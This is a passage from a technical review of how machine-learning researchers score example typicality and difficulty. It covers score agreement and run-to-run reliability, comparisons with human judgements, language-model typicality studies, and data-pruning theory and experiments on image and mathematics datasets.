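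They then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that explains the most variation between examples, then finds further sums uncorrelated with it. A single component explained about 85% of the variation and gave almost equal weight to every score. If ten scores all have the same correlation $r$ with each other, the main component's share is $(1+9r)/10$, so a share of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83. Variation specific to each of ensemble agreement, holdout retraining, forgetting and variance of gradients together made up about another 10%.

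Kwok and colleagues interpret the main component as a common notion of difficulty. Their result is good evidence that scores based on training mostly measure the same thing, but the 85% figure depends on which scores they included. Loss, accuracy and margin are all calculated from the same outputs of the same networks, so they were bound to agree. Adding several pixel-distance scores would almost certainly have lowered the figure.

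The high correlations also set a baseline for new scores. A new score that has a correlation of 0.8 with a compute-intensive score might match it no better than many existing scores that weren't designed as substitutes.

Architecture consistently affects the scores of some images. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet and VGG convolutional networks of different widths and depths, and tested whether each image's average score differed between designs. They then fitted a simple classifier to tell ResNet-20 from VGG-16 networks using the scores of the eight images that differed most reliably. For most types of score, it correctly identified every network in a separate set of runs. With the eight images least sensitive to architecture, it did no better than chance. The sensitive images looked harder to people, so which images count as atypical may depend on the architecture more than which count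 as typical.

### Agreement over a dataset and reliability for one example

A high correlation over a dataset is compatible with large differences for individual examples. Rearranging Spearman's formula gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between an example's two ranks, as a fraction of a large dataset:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{6}}.$$

| Rank correlation | Typical difference in rank | Places among 50,000 images |
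|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 20,400 |
| 0.6 | 26% | 12,900 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 6,500 |
| 0.98 | 6% | 2,900 |
| 0.999 | 1.3% | 650 |

A correlation of 0.9 is enough to separate most typical images from most atypical ones, but not to identify the ten most typical images in a dataset, which is what someone choosing prototypes to display usually wants.

Averaging over more networks makes the rankings more stable, but slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of C-scores for CIFAR-10, each from 9,000 networks (1,000 at each of nine training-set sizes), which is more than most people can train. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.9996, which still corresponds to a typical difference of about 400 places. With the five-run averages of Kwok and colleagues, the median shift in rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, but the 95% limit was 10% to 40%, or 5,000 to 20,000 places.

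Typical images are hard to rank because their scores are so close together, even though those scores vary less between runs than the scores of atypical images. For example, two typical images with average scores of 0.010 and 0.011 will often swap places if each score varies by 0.005 between runs. Two atypical images with averages of 0.4 and 0.9 will hardly ever swap, even if each score varies by 0.1. Kwok and colleagues also tried ranking images by the main component, but this was about as unstable as using an ordinary score.

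Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measure this instability as *reliability*, the share of the variation between examples that would reappear if someone retrained the network with a new random seed. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the examples' true averages and $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to the seed, the reliability of an average over $K$ runs is

$$R_K=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}=\frac{K R_1}{1+(K-1)R_1}.$$

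The reliability of a single run for EL2N was 0.58 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10. For *dynamic uncertainty*, which measures how much the probability of the recorded label fluctuates between epochs, it was 0.84 and 0.79. According to the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.95 on CIFAR-100 would take 14 runs for EL2N and four for dynamic uncertainty. The formula also fits the forgetting counts of Toneva and colleagues. They found a correlation of 0.89 between single runs, from which the formula predicts 0.976 between averages of five runs, and they found 0.98.

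Noise also makes different scores look less alike than they are. The expected correlation between two noisy scores is their true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$, where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are their reliabilities. For EL2N and dynamic uncertainty on CIFAR-100, Li and Ni observed a correlation of 0.64 between scores from different runs. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.58\times0.84}$ gives an estimated true correlation of 0.92. Their own, more conservative method gives 0.88. The two scores therefore rank examples in much the same way when averaged over enough runs, but comparing a single run of each understates this agreement.

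Taking both scores from the same training run can exaggerate their agreement, because the same random variation affects both. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of their two scores within a run. Kwok and colleagues found that GraNd from one run predicted EL2N from the same run better than the average GraNd over 40 runs did.

Correcting a correlation for noise is risky when reliability is low. Li and Ni repeated their comparison within each CIFAR-100 class, using about 500 images and two runs. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and the standard correction gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of the 100 classes. Prototypes are usually chosen within a class, so a good correlation over a whole dataset may not help much in choosing them.

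### Training images and held-out images

The common direction that Kwok and colleagues found applies only to training images. Baldock and colleagues, among others, had earlier proposed two dimensions of difficulty, one for images in the training set and one for images outside it. Kwok and colleagues suggest that adding scores for held-out images to the analysis would reveal a second shared direction, but they didn't test this.

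The two measures should disagree on some images, such as a 9 labelled as a 3, which a network can fit only by training on it. The same is probably true of the memorized exceptions.

For most images, however, the second dimension seems to be small. Learning speed, a training measure, has a correlation of 0.9 with the C-score, a held-out measure. At that correlation, the component the two scores share accounts for 95% of their combined variation. Some of the remaining 5% must come from noise and from the use of two architectures. A training record that covers the early epochs is therefore a good guide to how well the rest of CIFAR-10 supports an image, but it is less reliable for the mislabelled and ambiguous images that people often most want to find.

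### Transformers and language models

Few studies have repeated these comparisons on *transformers*, the architecture behind most current language models. The close agreement in C-scores between architectures was found in convolutional networks. The available studies of language models mostly test whether one measure is stable or compare the examples that different methods select.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied the order in which language models learn examples when they are trained to prefer one answer over another. Across ten runs with different models, of two to nine billion parameters, and different samples of the training data, the models learned 300 test examples in a consistent order. This suggests that learning order can carry over between language models, but it doesn't show whether other scores would give the same order.

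*Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement. It separated each method for choosing training data into a *representation*, such as embeddings, losses or gradients, and a rule for selecting examples from it. Methods that all aimed to select difficult examples could choose very different ones, and some preferred correctly classified examples far from the decision boundary. Selections overlapped more when two rules were applied to the same representation than when one rule was applied to two representations.

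They explain this by what each representation contains. Suppose that two texts have opposite labels but the same embedding, exactly on the decision boundary. Their losses are equal, but their loss gradients point in opposite directions, so only the gradients separate them. This agrees with the C-score results for images, where distances worked better when they took labels into account. It also helps to explain why Kwok and colleagues found so much more agreement, since most of their scores came from the same training records and used the recorded label.

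Language models also add a source of noise that image classifiers don't have, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, using a half-billion-parameter model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They called a problem difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. With eight attempts, a problem counts as difficult only if the model fails every time. A problem with a true success rate of exactly 10% is therefore labelled difficult with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%.

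The overlap between two lists of difficult problems was measured as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The estimated overlap was 0.63 with eight attempts per problem and 0.73 with sixteen. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 attempts per problem, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242. Most of the disagreement concerned problems near the 10% threshold.

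Much of this instability comes from sampling the model's answers rather than from training. With 32 attempts, lists from separately trained models had an overlap of 0.751, while two lists from the same model had an overlap of 0.798. Sampling new answers from one model therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as training a separate model. Combining runs didn't necessarily help. Individual runs gave between 145 and 150 difficult problems that the model occasionally solved, but two ways of combining five runs gave 74 and 228. For a fixed model, pooling 128 attempts into one estimate gave a more reproducible list (an overlap of 0.877) than splitting them into four blocks and requiring all four to agree (0.791).

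## Human judgements and annotations: what typical examples look like

The scores computed from trained networks mostly identify the same images as typical, but this doesn't show what those images look like or whether a person would also call them typical. Researchers have therefore compared the rankings with people's choices and described the highest- and lowest-ranked images.

### Picking the best and worst of nine

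Carlini and colleagues ran a study with 400 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each screen showed nine random images of one class from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, under the name of the class. Each worker saw only one class and picked either the best image on every screen or the worst on every screen. Together, the workers assessed more than 100,000 images. The researchers used questions with known answers to identify the few workers who were answering carelessly.

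The workers' choices correlated with all five scores. For MNIST, 25% of the choices for worst image fell in the bottom tenth of the ranking by adversarial distance. This figure would be about 10% if the choices were unrelated to the score, and about 61% if workers had always picked the lowest-ranked of the nine images, since that is the chance that nine random images include at least one from the bottom tenth ($1-0.9^9\approx0.61$). Differences between classes can't explain this agreement, since each worker compared images of a single class.

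In a side study, 50 people saw identical grids. Agreement was 80% on the worst image but only 27% on the best, where random choice would give 11%. If everyone picked at random among three or four equally good images, agreement would be roughly 27%. Most grids probably contain several good 3s and only one or two bad ones. The study is therefore much better evidence about the bottom of the rankings than about the top, because no score can reliably predict which image people will call the best if they don't agree on it.

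The workers' choices support the claim that the scores track how clear an image is to people, but they don't test whether the scores measure how common it is. The instructions for choosing the worst image told workers to pick any image that didn't belong to the class or, if all nine belonged, the one that was "hardest to tell what it is". A dog in a costume may be rare in a dataset but easy to recognise, so a worker following these instructions would have little reason to pick it. The workers also never saw the rest of the dataset, so they could only compare each image with the others on the screen and with their own idea of the class.

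### The top and bottom of the rankings

The C-score and the variance of gradients measure very different things but rank similar images as typical. Jiang and colleagues found that, in many ImageNet classes, the images with the highest C-scores were centred close-ups of a representative object, with similar shapes and colours. Agarwal and colleagues describe the images with low variance of gradients as uncluttered, often with a white background and the object clearly in the middle.

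In the least typical images, the object is hard to make out. Some of the ImageNet photographs with the lowest C-scores barely show it, so a viewer has to infer it from the surroundings. Jiang and colleagues marked some of the lowest-ranked CIFAR images by hand as possibly mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical in form, such as a burning "forest" and a fallen "bottle". Images with high variance of gradients tend to have cluttered backgrounds from which the object doesn't stand out. Many show it from above or from the side, partly hidden, or badly blurred.

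The two descriptions seem to conflict over close-ups, which are typical by the C-score, while very tight framing is a sign of atypical images by the variance of gradients. The difference may be how tight the framing is. An object that fills the frame is easy to recognise, but a closer shot cuts off its outline.

These descriptions are weaker evidence than the Mechanical Turk study because the researchers knew the scores when they looked at the images, and they looked mainly at the extremes. For example, Agarwal and colleagues displayed the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring images for a class or a dataset. Features that stand out in those images may explain little about how the images between them are ranked.

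The most typical images of one class can resemble those of another. In CIFAR-10, for example, the top-ranked trucks and automobiles look quite similar. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members of everyday categories share few attributes with members of contrasting categories, but an image can evidently have a high C-score even if it shares many.

What counts as typical can also change during training. In the first few epochs, the CIFAR-100 apples with the lowest variance of gradients were disproportionately red, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a bias towards colour. By the end of training, the lowest-scoring apples had plain backgrounds. The early result is hard to interpret, because low scores at that stage are associated with higher error rates.

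### How images differ from their prototypes

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, collected descriptions on a much larger scale. Their annotators labelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, and a random 12,000 training images. What is unusual about a photograph is hard to describe when it is seen alone, so the annotators compared each one with three prototypes of its class. The prototypes were the correctly classified images to which a ResNet-50 gave the highest probabilities.

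For each image, a trained annotator ticked which of sixteen possible differences from its prototypes applied, described them in a sentence and summed up the main one in a word or two. For one photograph of a cow, the annotator ticked pose, background and colour, among others, described it as a cow in water at the beach and summed it up as "beach, far-away". The team then used a language model to choose which ticked differences best matched the written description. The table gives the results for ten of the sixteen differences in the validation set.

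| Difference from the prototypes | Images with this difference | Share of all images | Images with this as the main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose or position | 39,862 | 80% | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 71% | 14,743 |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 31% | 5,938 |
| Colour | 12,995 | 26% | 6,138 |
| Subcategory, such as a different breed | 3,606 | 7% | 586 |
| Smaller object | 2,866 | 6% | 1,449 |
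| Other prominent objects | 1,837 | 4% | 41 |
| Object partly outside the frame | 1,504 | 3% | 640 |
| Texture | 878 | 2% | 283 |
| Object hidden behind another | 219 | 0.4% | 80 |

An image can differ from its three prototypes and still be typical. If 80% of images differ from their prototypes in pose, a different pose is normal. Hidden objects are a better sign of an atypical image, because they are common at the bottom of the variance-of-gradients ranking but very rare in the dataset as a whole.

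Networks have the most trouble with less common differences. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues divided a network's error rate on images with a given main difference by its error rate on all images. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, hidden objects and subcategory, so it got about a third of those images wrong. It did comparatively well on images that differed in pose, pattern or brightness. The team tested about 2,200 models and found much the same strengths and weaknesses across architectures and training methods.

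Wrong labels may explain part of this pattern. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones, they found that the original labels were least accurate for the kinds of image that the best models got wrong. For example, a dog of an unusual breed may be hard for a network to classify and is also hard for a person to label.

The annotations also depend on the choice of prototypes, and another network might well have supplied different ones. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50 classified the prototypes correctly 99.4% of the time on average, and they conclude that all good models seem to agree on this set. However, a model can classify an image correctly without ranking it among the three best of its class. Only one person annotated each image, apart from a subset that several people reviewed to check quality.

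### Three sets of images from combined scores

The memorized exceptions and the 1s with serifs belong to two of the three sets that Carlini and colleagues found by combining their scores. They defined these sets using a "boundary" measure, which combines adversarial distance with holdout retraining, and an "ensemble" measure, which combines ensemble agreement with confidence. Their paper lists adversarial distance and holdout retraining for both measures, apparently by mistake.

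| Set | Selection rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical prototypes | among the best represented on all five scores, with no stated cut-off | plain airplanes in CIFAR-10 |
| Memorized exceptions | best quarter on the ensemble measure, worse half on both the boundary measure and private training | "shirts" that look like dresses |
| Uncommon submodes | worst quarter on private training, better half on the other measures | 1s with serifs |

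A small change to the image, or further training on other data, can easily undo a network's confident answer for a memorized exception. In Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, about 10% of the 5,000 images with the smallest adversarial distances met the definition of a memorized exception.

Carlini and colleagues also list the ImageNet classes in which they found memorized exceptions, including sunglass and sunglasses, missile and projectile, laptop and notebook, Eskimo dog and Siberian husky, and all three sizes of schnauzer. In such cases, the image may be an ordinary picture of its subject, but the division into classes is odd. Two labels would fit the photograph about equally well, so the network has to memorize which one the dataset uses.

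Uncommon submodes show the opposite pattern. For example, a 1 with a serif is far from the decision boundary, and ordinary networks learn it easily. Carlini and colleagues clustered the images in each set to separate such groups, using a method that can leave outliers unassigned.

They expect the canonical prototypes to be free of misleading images, which is plausible, since an image has to do well on five scores to be included. They also suggest that these prototypes cover the data well, which is doubtful, because the rule excludes any image that does badly under private training, including the serif 1s. The remaining images are plain and central, so someone who wanted to see the variety in a class would have to look at the uncommon submodes too.

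### Typical of which class, and of whose photographs

The features that make an image typical differ between classes. In ImageNet-X, photographs of dogs vary more than average in pose and background, but less in pattern, colour and shape. Clothing and household goods vary more than average in pattern and colour, but less in pose.

Some classes hardly have a typical look. Jiang and colleagues calculated the average and spread of the C-scores in each ImageNet class. The class "projectile" was among the most diverse, while "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, was among the most uniform. Most classes lie in between, with a large group of very regular images and a tail of rare or ambiguous ones. The tail is longer for car wheels than for school buses. In a diverse class such as "projectile", an image may count as typical only because the others are even less alike.

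The category itself also determines which features matter. Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, illustrate this with an experiment on the German words *Stuhl* (a chair) and *Sessel* (a comfortable chair), in which the central examples of a chair changed with the criterion. To capture this in a network, they measure the distance between an image and a class prototype as

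$$\delta=\sum_j |\omega_j|\,|f_j-\mu_j|,$$

where $f_j$ is the image's value for feature $j$, $\mu_j$ is the average value among typical members of the class, and $\omega_j$ is the relevance of that feature to the class. Suppose an object differs from the average by 0.2 in colour and 0.9 in shape. If colour has a relevance of 1 and shape 0.1, the distance is 0.29. If the two relevances are swapped, it is 0.92. The same object can be typical of one category and atypical of another even though its features haven't changed. The formula can't be the whole definition of typicality, however, since something else has to identify the typical members before anyone can calculate $\mu_j$.

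Typicality also depends on who supplied the data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 wedding photographs, and 980 show a white dress while 20 show a red one. Most of the scores would probably rank the red dresses near the bottom, and private training would be especially likely to do so. Yet red is a traditional colour for brides in much of India and China. The photographs are atypical of this collection, but the ranking doesn't measure what is usual at weddings.

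The same reasoning applies to languages and dialects that are scarce in a text collection. Zhang and colleagues found that multilingual pages were among the most memorized documents in their data. Such a page may be ordinary to the people who wrote it. Removing the lowest-ranked examples as noise therefore risks removing a minority's data, and users who are shown the highest-ranked ones may take the majority's habits as the norm.

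An auditor could test for this by comparing each group's share of the lowest-ranked examples with its share of the whole dataset. The test requires group labels, and Agarwal and colleagues note that information such as race or gender is often expensive or intrusive to collect. They therefore propose ranking the images without these labels and having people inspect the lowest-ranked ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest using C-scores to balance what a network learns from common and rare kinds of example, so that underrepresented groups are treated fairly, but they didn't test this.

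### Choosing examples to teach with

A good teaching example need not be the most typical one. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) showed 24 adults three invented alien species. The members of each species varied gradually between two forms, so each member had a position between 0 and 1. Participants chose one, two or three members to teach a trainee to recognise the species.

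When people could choose only one example, they most often chose the middle of the range, but this accounted for just 26% of choices, and another 25% went to the two ends. When they could choose more, they spread their choices across the range, most often picking 0 and 1 for two examples, and 0, 0.5 and 1 for three.

Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several selection rules applied to the embeddings of two networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer. One rule ranked the aliens by their average similarity to all the others and took the top few. With the ResNet, its three choices were at about 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55, so it picked practically the same alien three times. Another rule chose the set $S$ that maximises

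$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\in S}\ \mathrm{sim}(i,j),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two aliens. This is k-medoids with one minus the similarity as the distance. Its three choices were at 0, 0.5 and 0.88, much closer to what people chose. A rule that also rewarded differences between the chosen aliens gave 0, 0.5 and 1, the same as the most common human choice.

The experiment's main result is that people who can show several examples don't pick the most typical ones, though the experiment was small and real classes vary in many more ways than a single line can represent. A display of the top few images from a typicality ranking would therefore differ from what most of these participants would have chosen. The vision transformer usually matched people's choices better than the ResNet did, but with two examples, the k-medoids rule came closer when it used the ResNet.

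### Networks' and people's typicality judgements

For photographs, networks' typicality scores seem to match human judgements fairly well. *What is the doggest dog?* compared 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their scores largely agreed on which images were typical, and mostly matched people's judgements. This adds to the evidence that the common direction among typicality scores isn't limited to convolutional networks.

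The results for language models depend on how researchers measure typicality. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including two of Rosch's. They then clustered the items using embeddings from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The clusters matched the human categories fairly well, with average agreement of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

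The models did less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured the similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category's name, for example "robin" and "bird", and compared this with people's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model designed to represent text, but below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. The layers that separated the categories best were even worse at capturing typicality. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts and lose distinctions that matter to people.

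That conclusion may go too far, because a model can have information that this similarity doesn't reflect. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier tests that used other methods. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), models judged sentences that placed an item in a category, and the correlations with human ratings were between 0.24 and 0.41. When Heyman and Heyman (2024) asked ChatGPT directly for typicality ratings, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.64. Much of the gap could come from the method, though the models differed as well. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) tested eight language and ten vision architectures on 27 categories, and the language models matched people's ratings better than the vision models did.

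Pedrotti and colleagues tested more specific categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or glasses, and gave eight open models the same task. The best model's five most readily produced examples overlapped with people's by only 24% on average. The overlap was higher for dogs. People's top five were Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever, and the model's top five included three of these plus beagle and Siberian husky.

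The models did somewhat better when they only had to recognise the more typical of two examples. The strongest model gave a higher probability to the sentence with the more readily named example in 73% of the categories for which people had produced up to five examples, and in 61% of those with more than ten, where guessing would give 50% in both cases. Pedrotti and colleagues caution that models trained largely on English may not reflect the preferences of Italian speakers. The participants were also all between 18 and 35, so the human ranking reflects only that age group.

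Language models' answers also vary less than people's. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared their word associations with those of 100 people for each of 490 cue words. People averaged 38.4 on a measure of response variety, while models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families averaged 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4 respectively. Models with less varied answers generally gave answers that were more typical of people's. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random, generally made its answers less typical. A model that gives very typical answers may therefore represent a group of people badly, because it leaves out the less common answers that many of them would give.

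## Training experiments: typical examples against atypical ones

If prototypes can summarise a dataset, as Bien and Tibshirani's definition implies, a network trained only on prototypes should do nearly as well as one trained on everything. Several groups have tested this by ranking training examples by typicality, training networks on part of the ranking and measuring their accuracy on the ordinary test set. The results need to be compared with those from other subsets of the same size, especially random ones, because large datasets contain many similar examples and almost any big subset gives fairly good accuracy.

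### Slices of a ranked dataset

Carlini and colleagues ranked the training images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adversarial distance and trained networks on slices of 5,000 consecutive images. On MNIST, the 5,000 least typical images gave the highest test accuracy, nearly 99%. On the other two datasets, slices from the middle of the ranking did best. The best CIFAR-10 slice started at the 60th percentile, counting up from the least typical image, and gave 77%.

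They think the difference comes from how hard the datasets are. MNIST is so easy that a network learns little from thousands of plain digits, whereas 5,000 unusual photographs are too hard to learn from on their own. Wrong labels probably matter too, because the least typical slices of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain many mislabelled and ambiguous images. Adding 10% label noise lowered accuracy by about 10%, whichever slice they used.

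Class balance may also have contributed. Some classes rank lower than others overall, so a slice from either end would have too many images of some classes and too few of others. This imbalance would favour slices from the middle.

A second experiment compared training on the most typical images with training on the same number of the least typical, across a range of training set sizes. On MNIST, the least typical images were better at every size. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the most typical images were better for small training sets, but the least typical ones overtook them at roughly 10,000 images on Fashion-MNIST and roughly 20,000 on CIFAR-10.

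Networks trained only on the most typical images were extremely accurate on typical test images, and nearly all their extra errors were on atypical ones. This suggests that prototypes can replace the typical part of a dataset but not the rest.

Training on typical images also made networks somewhat more robust to adversarial examples. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples had to differ more from the original images when the network was trained on 5,000 typical images than when it was trained on mostly atypical ones. This is expected because the ranking selects images far from the decision boundary, which leaves a wide gap for the new network's boundary. Networks trained on typical slices were only about as robust as one trained on the whole dataset.

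### Scarce and plentiful data

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) explained this kind of crossover with a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model uses a *perceptron*, a classifier that multiplies each of $N$ input numbers by a weight, adds the products and answers according to the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with weights $T$ labels $P$ random inputs, and a "student" perceptron has to learn the teacher's rule from these labelled examples.

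To rank the examples, they briefly train a separate student with weights $J$. An example with input $x$ and label $y$ (1 or −1) has the margin

$$m = J\cdot(y\,x).$$

Examples with a large margin are easy. A new student is trained on only a fraction $f$ of the examples, and its test error is calculated. When there are few examples per weight ($P/N$ is small), keeping the easiest examples gives the lowest error, and keeping the hardest gives a higher error than keeping random ones. When there are many examples per weight, keeping the hardest gives a lower error than keeping random ones.

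An even simpler learner shows why easy examples help when data are scarce. Suppose that each input consists of 200 independent random numbers with variance 1, and that the student's weights are the average of $yx$ over 100 examples. This average has a component along the teacher's weights equal to the examples' mean margin, plus noise of length about $\sqrt{199/100}=1.41$ in the other 199 directions. The student's error rate is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180°.

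| 100 examples chosen from 200 | Mean margin | Angle from the teacher | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest half | 1.27 | 48° | 27% |
| Random half | 0.80 | 61° | 34% |
| Hardest half | 0.32 | 77° | 43% |

This averaging learner would learn better from easy examples, however many examples it had. A perceptron trained until it fits every example can also benefit from hard ones, because an example close to the boundary limits where the boundary can be. If the inputs are single numbers, two examples with different labels at 0.1 and 0.9 allow a boundary anywhere between them, but two at 0.49 and 0.51 almost fix its position.

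Sorscher and colleagues found the same change of strategy when they trained a ResNet-18 on parts of CIFAR-10 ranked by EL2N. Their crossover differs slightly from the one in Carlini and colleagues' slice experiments, which changed the number of images kept from a fixed dataset. Sorscher and colleagues also changed the size of the dataset before pruning.

The theory also predicts how much pruning could reduce the number of examples needed. With random examples, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to their number. If the engineer keeps only the hardest examples, and keeps a smaller share of the original dataset as it grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number kept. This requires a very accurate ranking. If $J$ is 10° away from the teacher, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further improvement, and at 20° the limit is 46%.

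"Beyond neural scaling laws" compared ten scores for choosing which ImageNet images to discard, two of them based on prototypes. One of these two ranks each image by its distance to the nearest k-means centre in the embedding of a network trained without labels. Discarding the 20% of images closest to a centre left accuracy almost unchanged. This matched the result for memorization scores, which require training thousands of networks, and most of the other scores did worse. Using ten times as many centres as classes, or a tenth as many, did not affect accuracy.

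The method finds the most prototypical images in order to discard them, whereas a summary would keep them. The most typical black swans, for example, were nearly interchangeable, so a network loses little if some are missing. The result also agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that removing memorized images reduces accuracy more than removing random ones.

Networks pretrained on a lot of data need far fewer examples for fine-tuning. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well when fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on all of it.

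### The quality of the labels

Sorscher and colleagues assume that every label is correct. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) drops this assumption, and the best strategy depends on the labels as well as the amount of data.

Their model is also linear. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Three lists of weights play different roles:

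- $w_*$ determines the true labels, $\mathrm{sign}(x\cdot w_*)$, which the test uses.
- $w_g$, the *generator*, determines the training labels, $\mathrm{sign}(x\cdot w_g)$, some of which may be wrong.
- $w_o$, the *oracle*, ranks the examples by difficulty.

An example's margin is $|x\cdot w_o|$, its distance from the oracle's decision boundary. The "keep hard" rule keeps examples with margins below a threshold, and the "keep easy" rule keeps those above one. The learner then chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

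$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\frac{(x_i\cdot w-y_i)^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 for examples it keeps and 0 for the others, and $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large weights.

The quality of the training labels is $\rho$, the cosine of the angle between $w_g$ and $w_*$. The share of wrong labels is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, so it is 0 when $\rho=1$ and 14% when $\rho=0.9$. A similar cosine measures the quality of the oracle.

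Dohmatob and colleagues derive an exact formula for the test error when $n$ and $d$ are both very large. They use it to prove which examples are best to keep when data is plentiful, the penalty approaches zero, the oracle is excellent and the share of examples to keep is fixed. Under these conditions, the only rule that gives the lowest error is to keep the hardest examples if the training labels are also excellent, or the easiest if the labels are imperfect.

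The reason is that wrong labels in this model are concentrated near the true boundary. For an example at distance $m$ from it, the chance of a wrong label is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\rho\,m}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho=0.9$, this is 42% at a distance of 0.1 but only 2% at a distance of 1. Keeping the hardest examples therefore keeps a large share of the wrong labels.

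Real labelling errors may not follow this pattern. The oracle's margin ignores the recorded label, so a clear 9 labelled as a 3 would count as easy, and "keep easy" would retain it. Dohmatob and colleagues also give an error formula for an oracle that discards examples whose labels it disagrees with, but their theorem on the best strategy covers only the oracle that ignores labels.

The theorem compares ways of keeping the same number of examples, so it doesn't show whether pruning is better than using all of them. Simulations explored that question by combining small or large datasets with perfect or imperfect labels. In three of the four combinations, the error was lowest with no pruning. Keeping a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error only when the dataset was large and the labels were perfect. The exact curves may be unreliable, because the stated settings align the oracle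 perfectly with the true labels but only partly with the training labels, which is impossible when the two sets of labels are the same.

Another test, on ImageNet, used one network to label the training images for a new network and rank them by difficulty. The new network learned better from easy examples when the labelling network had been trained on 160,000 images, and from hard examples when it had been trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, the new network did almost as well as one trained on the true labels. This fits the theory, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of label quality, since both increased together.

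### Small sets of hard problems for language models

Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to interpret two results from early 2025 in which a small, carefully chosen set of mathematics problems greatly improved a language model. *LIMO* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on 817 worked solutions scored 57.1% on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. It attributes this to knowledge the model already had from pretraining, which a few good demonstrations were enough to bring out. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning.

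On the hardest AIME questions, however, other studies found that more data helped. Dohmatob and colleagues collected these figures, all for models with 32 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning examples | All AIME 2024 problems, one attempt | Hard AIME questions, average of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% (s1) | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
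| 59,000 | 53.3% (s1's larger pool) | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | – | 64.9% |

They interpret the original model as a good generator for most AIME problems, so a few hard examples are enough to refine its existing abilities. They consider it a poor generator for the hardest problems, where it needs much more data to learn the basics.

The figures for s1 are weaker evidence than they look, because the 56.7% depends on *budget forcing*, which makes the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it is about to stop. Without it, the same model scored 50.0%, slightly below the 53.3% scored by the model trained on the full pool of 59,000 problems. The test has only 30 problems, so these three scores correspond to 17, 15 and 16 correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues did show that selection mattered for small sets, since training on 1,000 problems chosen at random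 from the pool gave only 36.7%, or 11 correct answers.

The comparison with the theory is also loose. In s1, Muennighoff and colleagues took the written-out reasoning from Google's Gemini, not from the model they were fine-tuning, so the original model wasn't the generator in the theory's sense. The labels weren't excellent either, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. They kept the wrong solutions because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

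Difficulty was only one of the criteria s1 used to select problems. It removed every problem that either of two existing models could solve, which helped to cut the pool to 24,496, and then sampled across 50 subjects, favouring long solutions. Choosing only the longest solutions, or only for variety of subject, gave much worse results. A hard problem may also be quite typical of competition mathematics, so s1 doesn't really compare typical examples with atypical ones.

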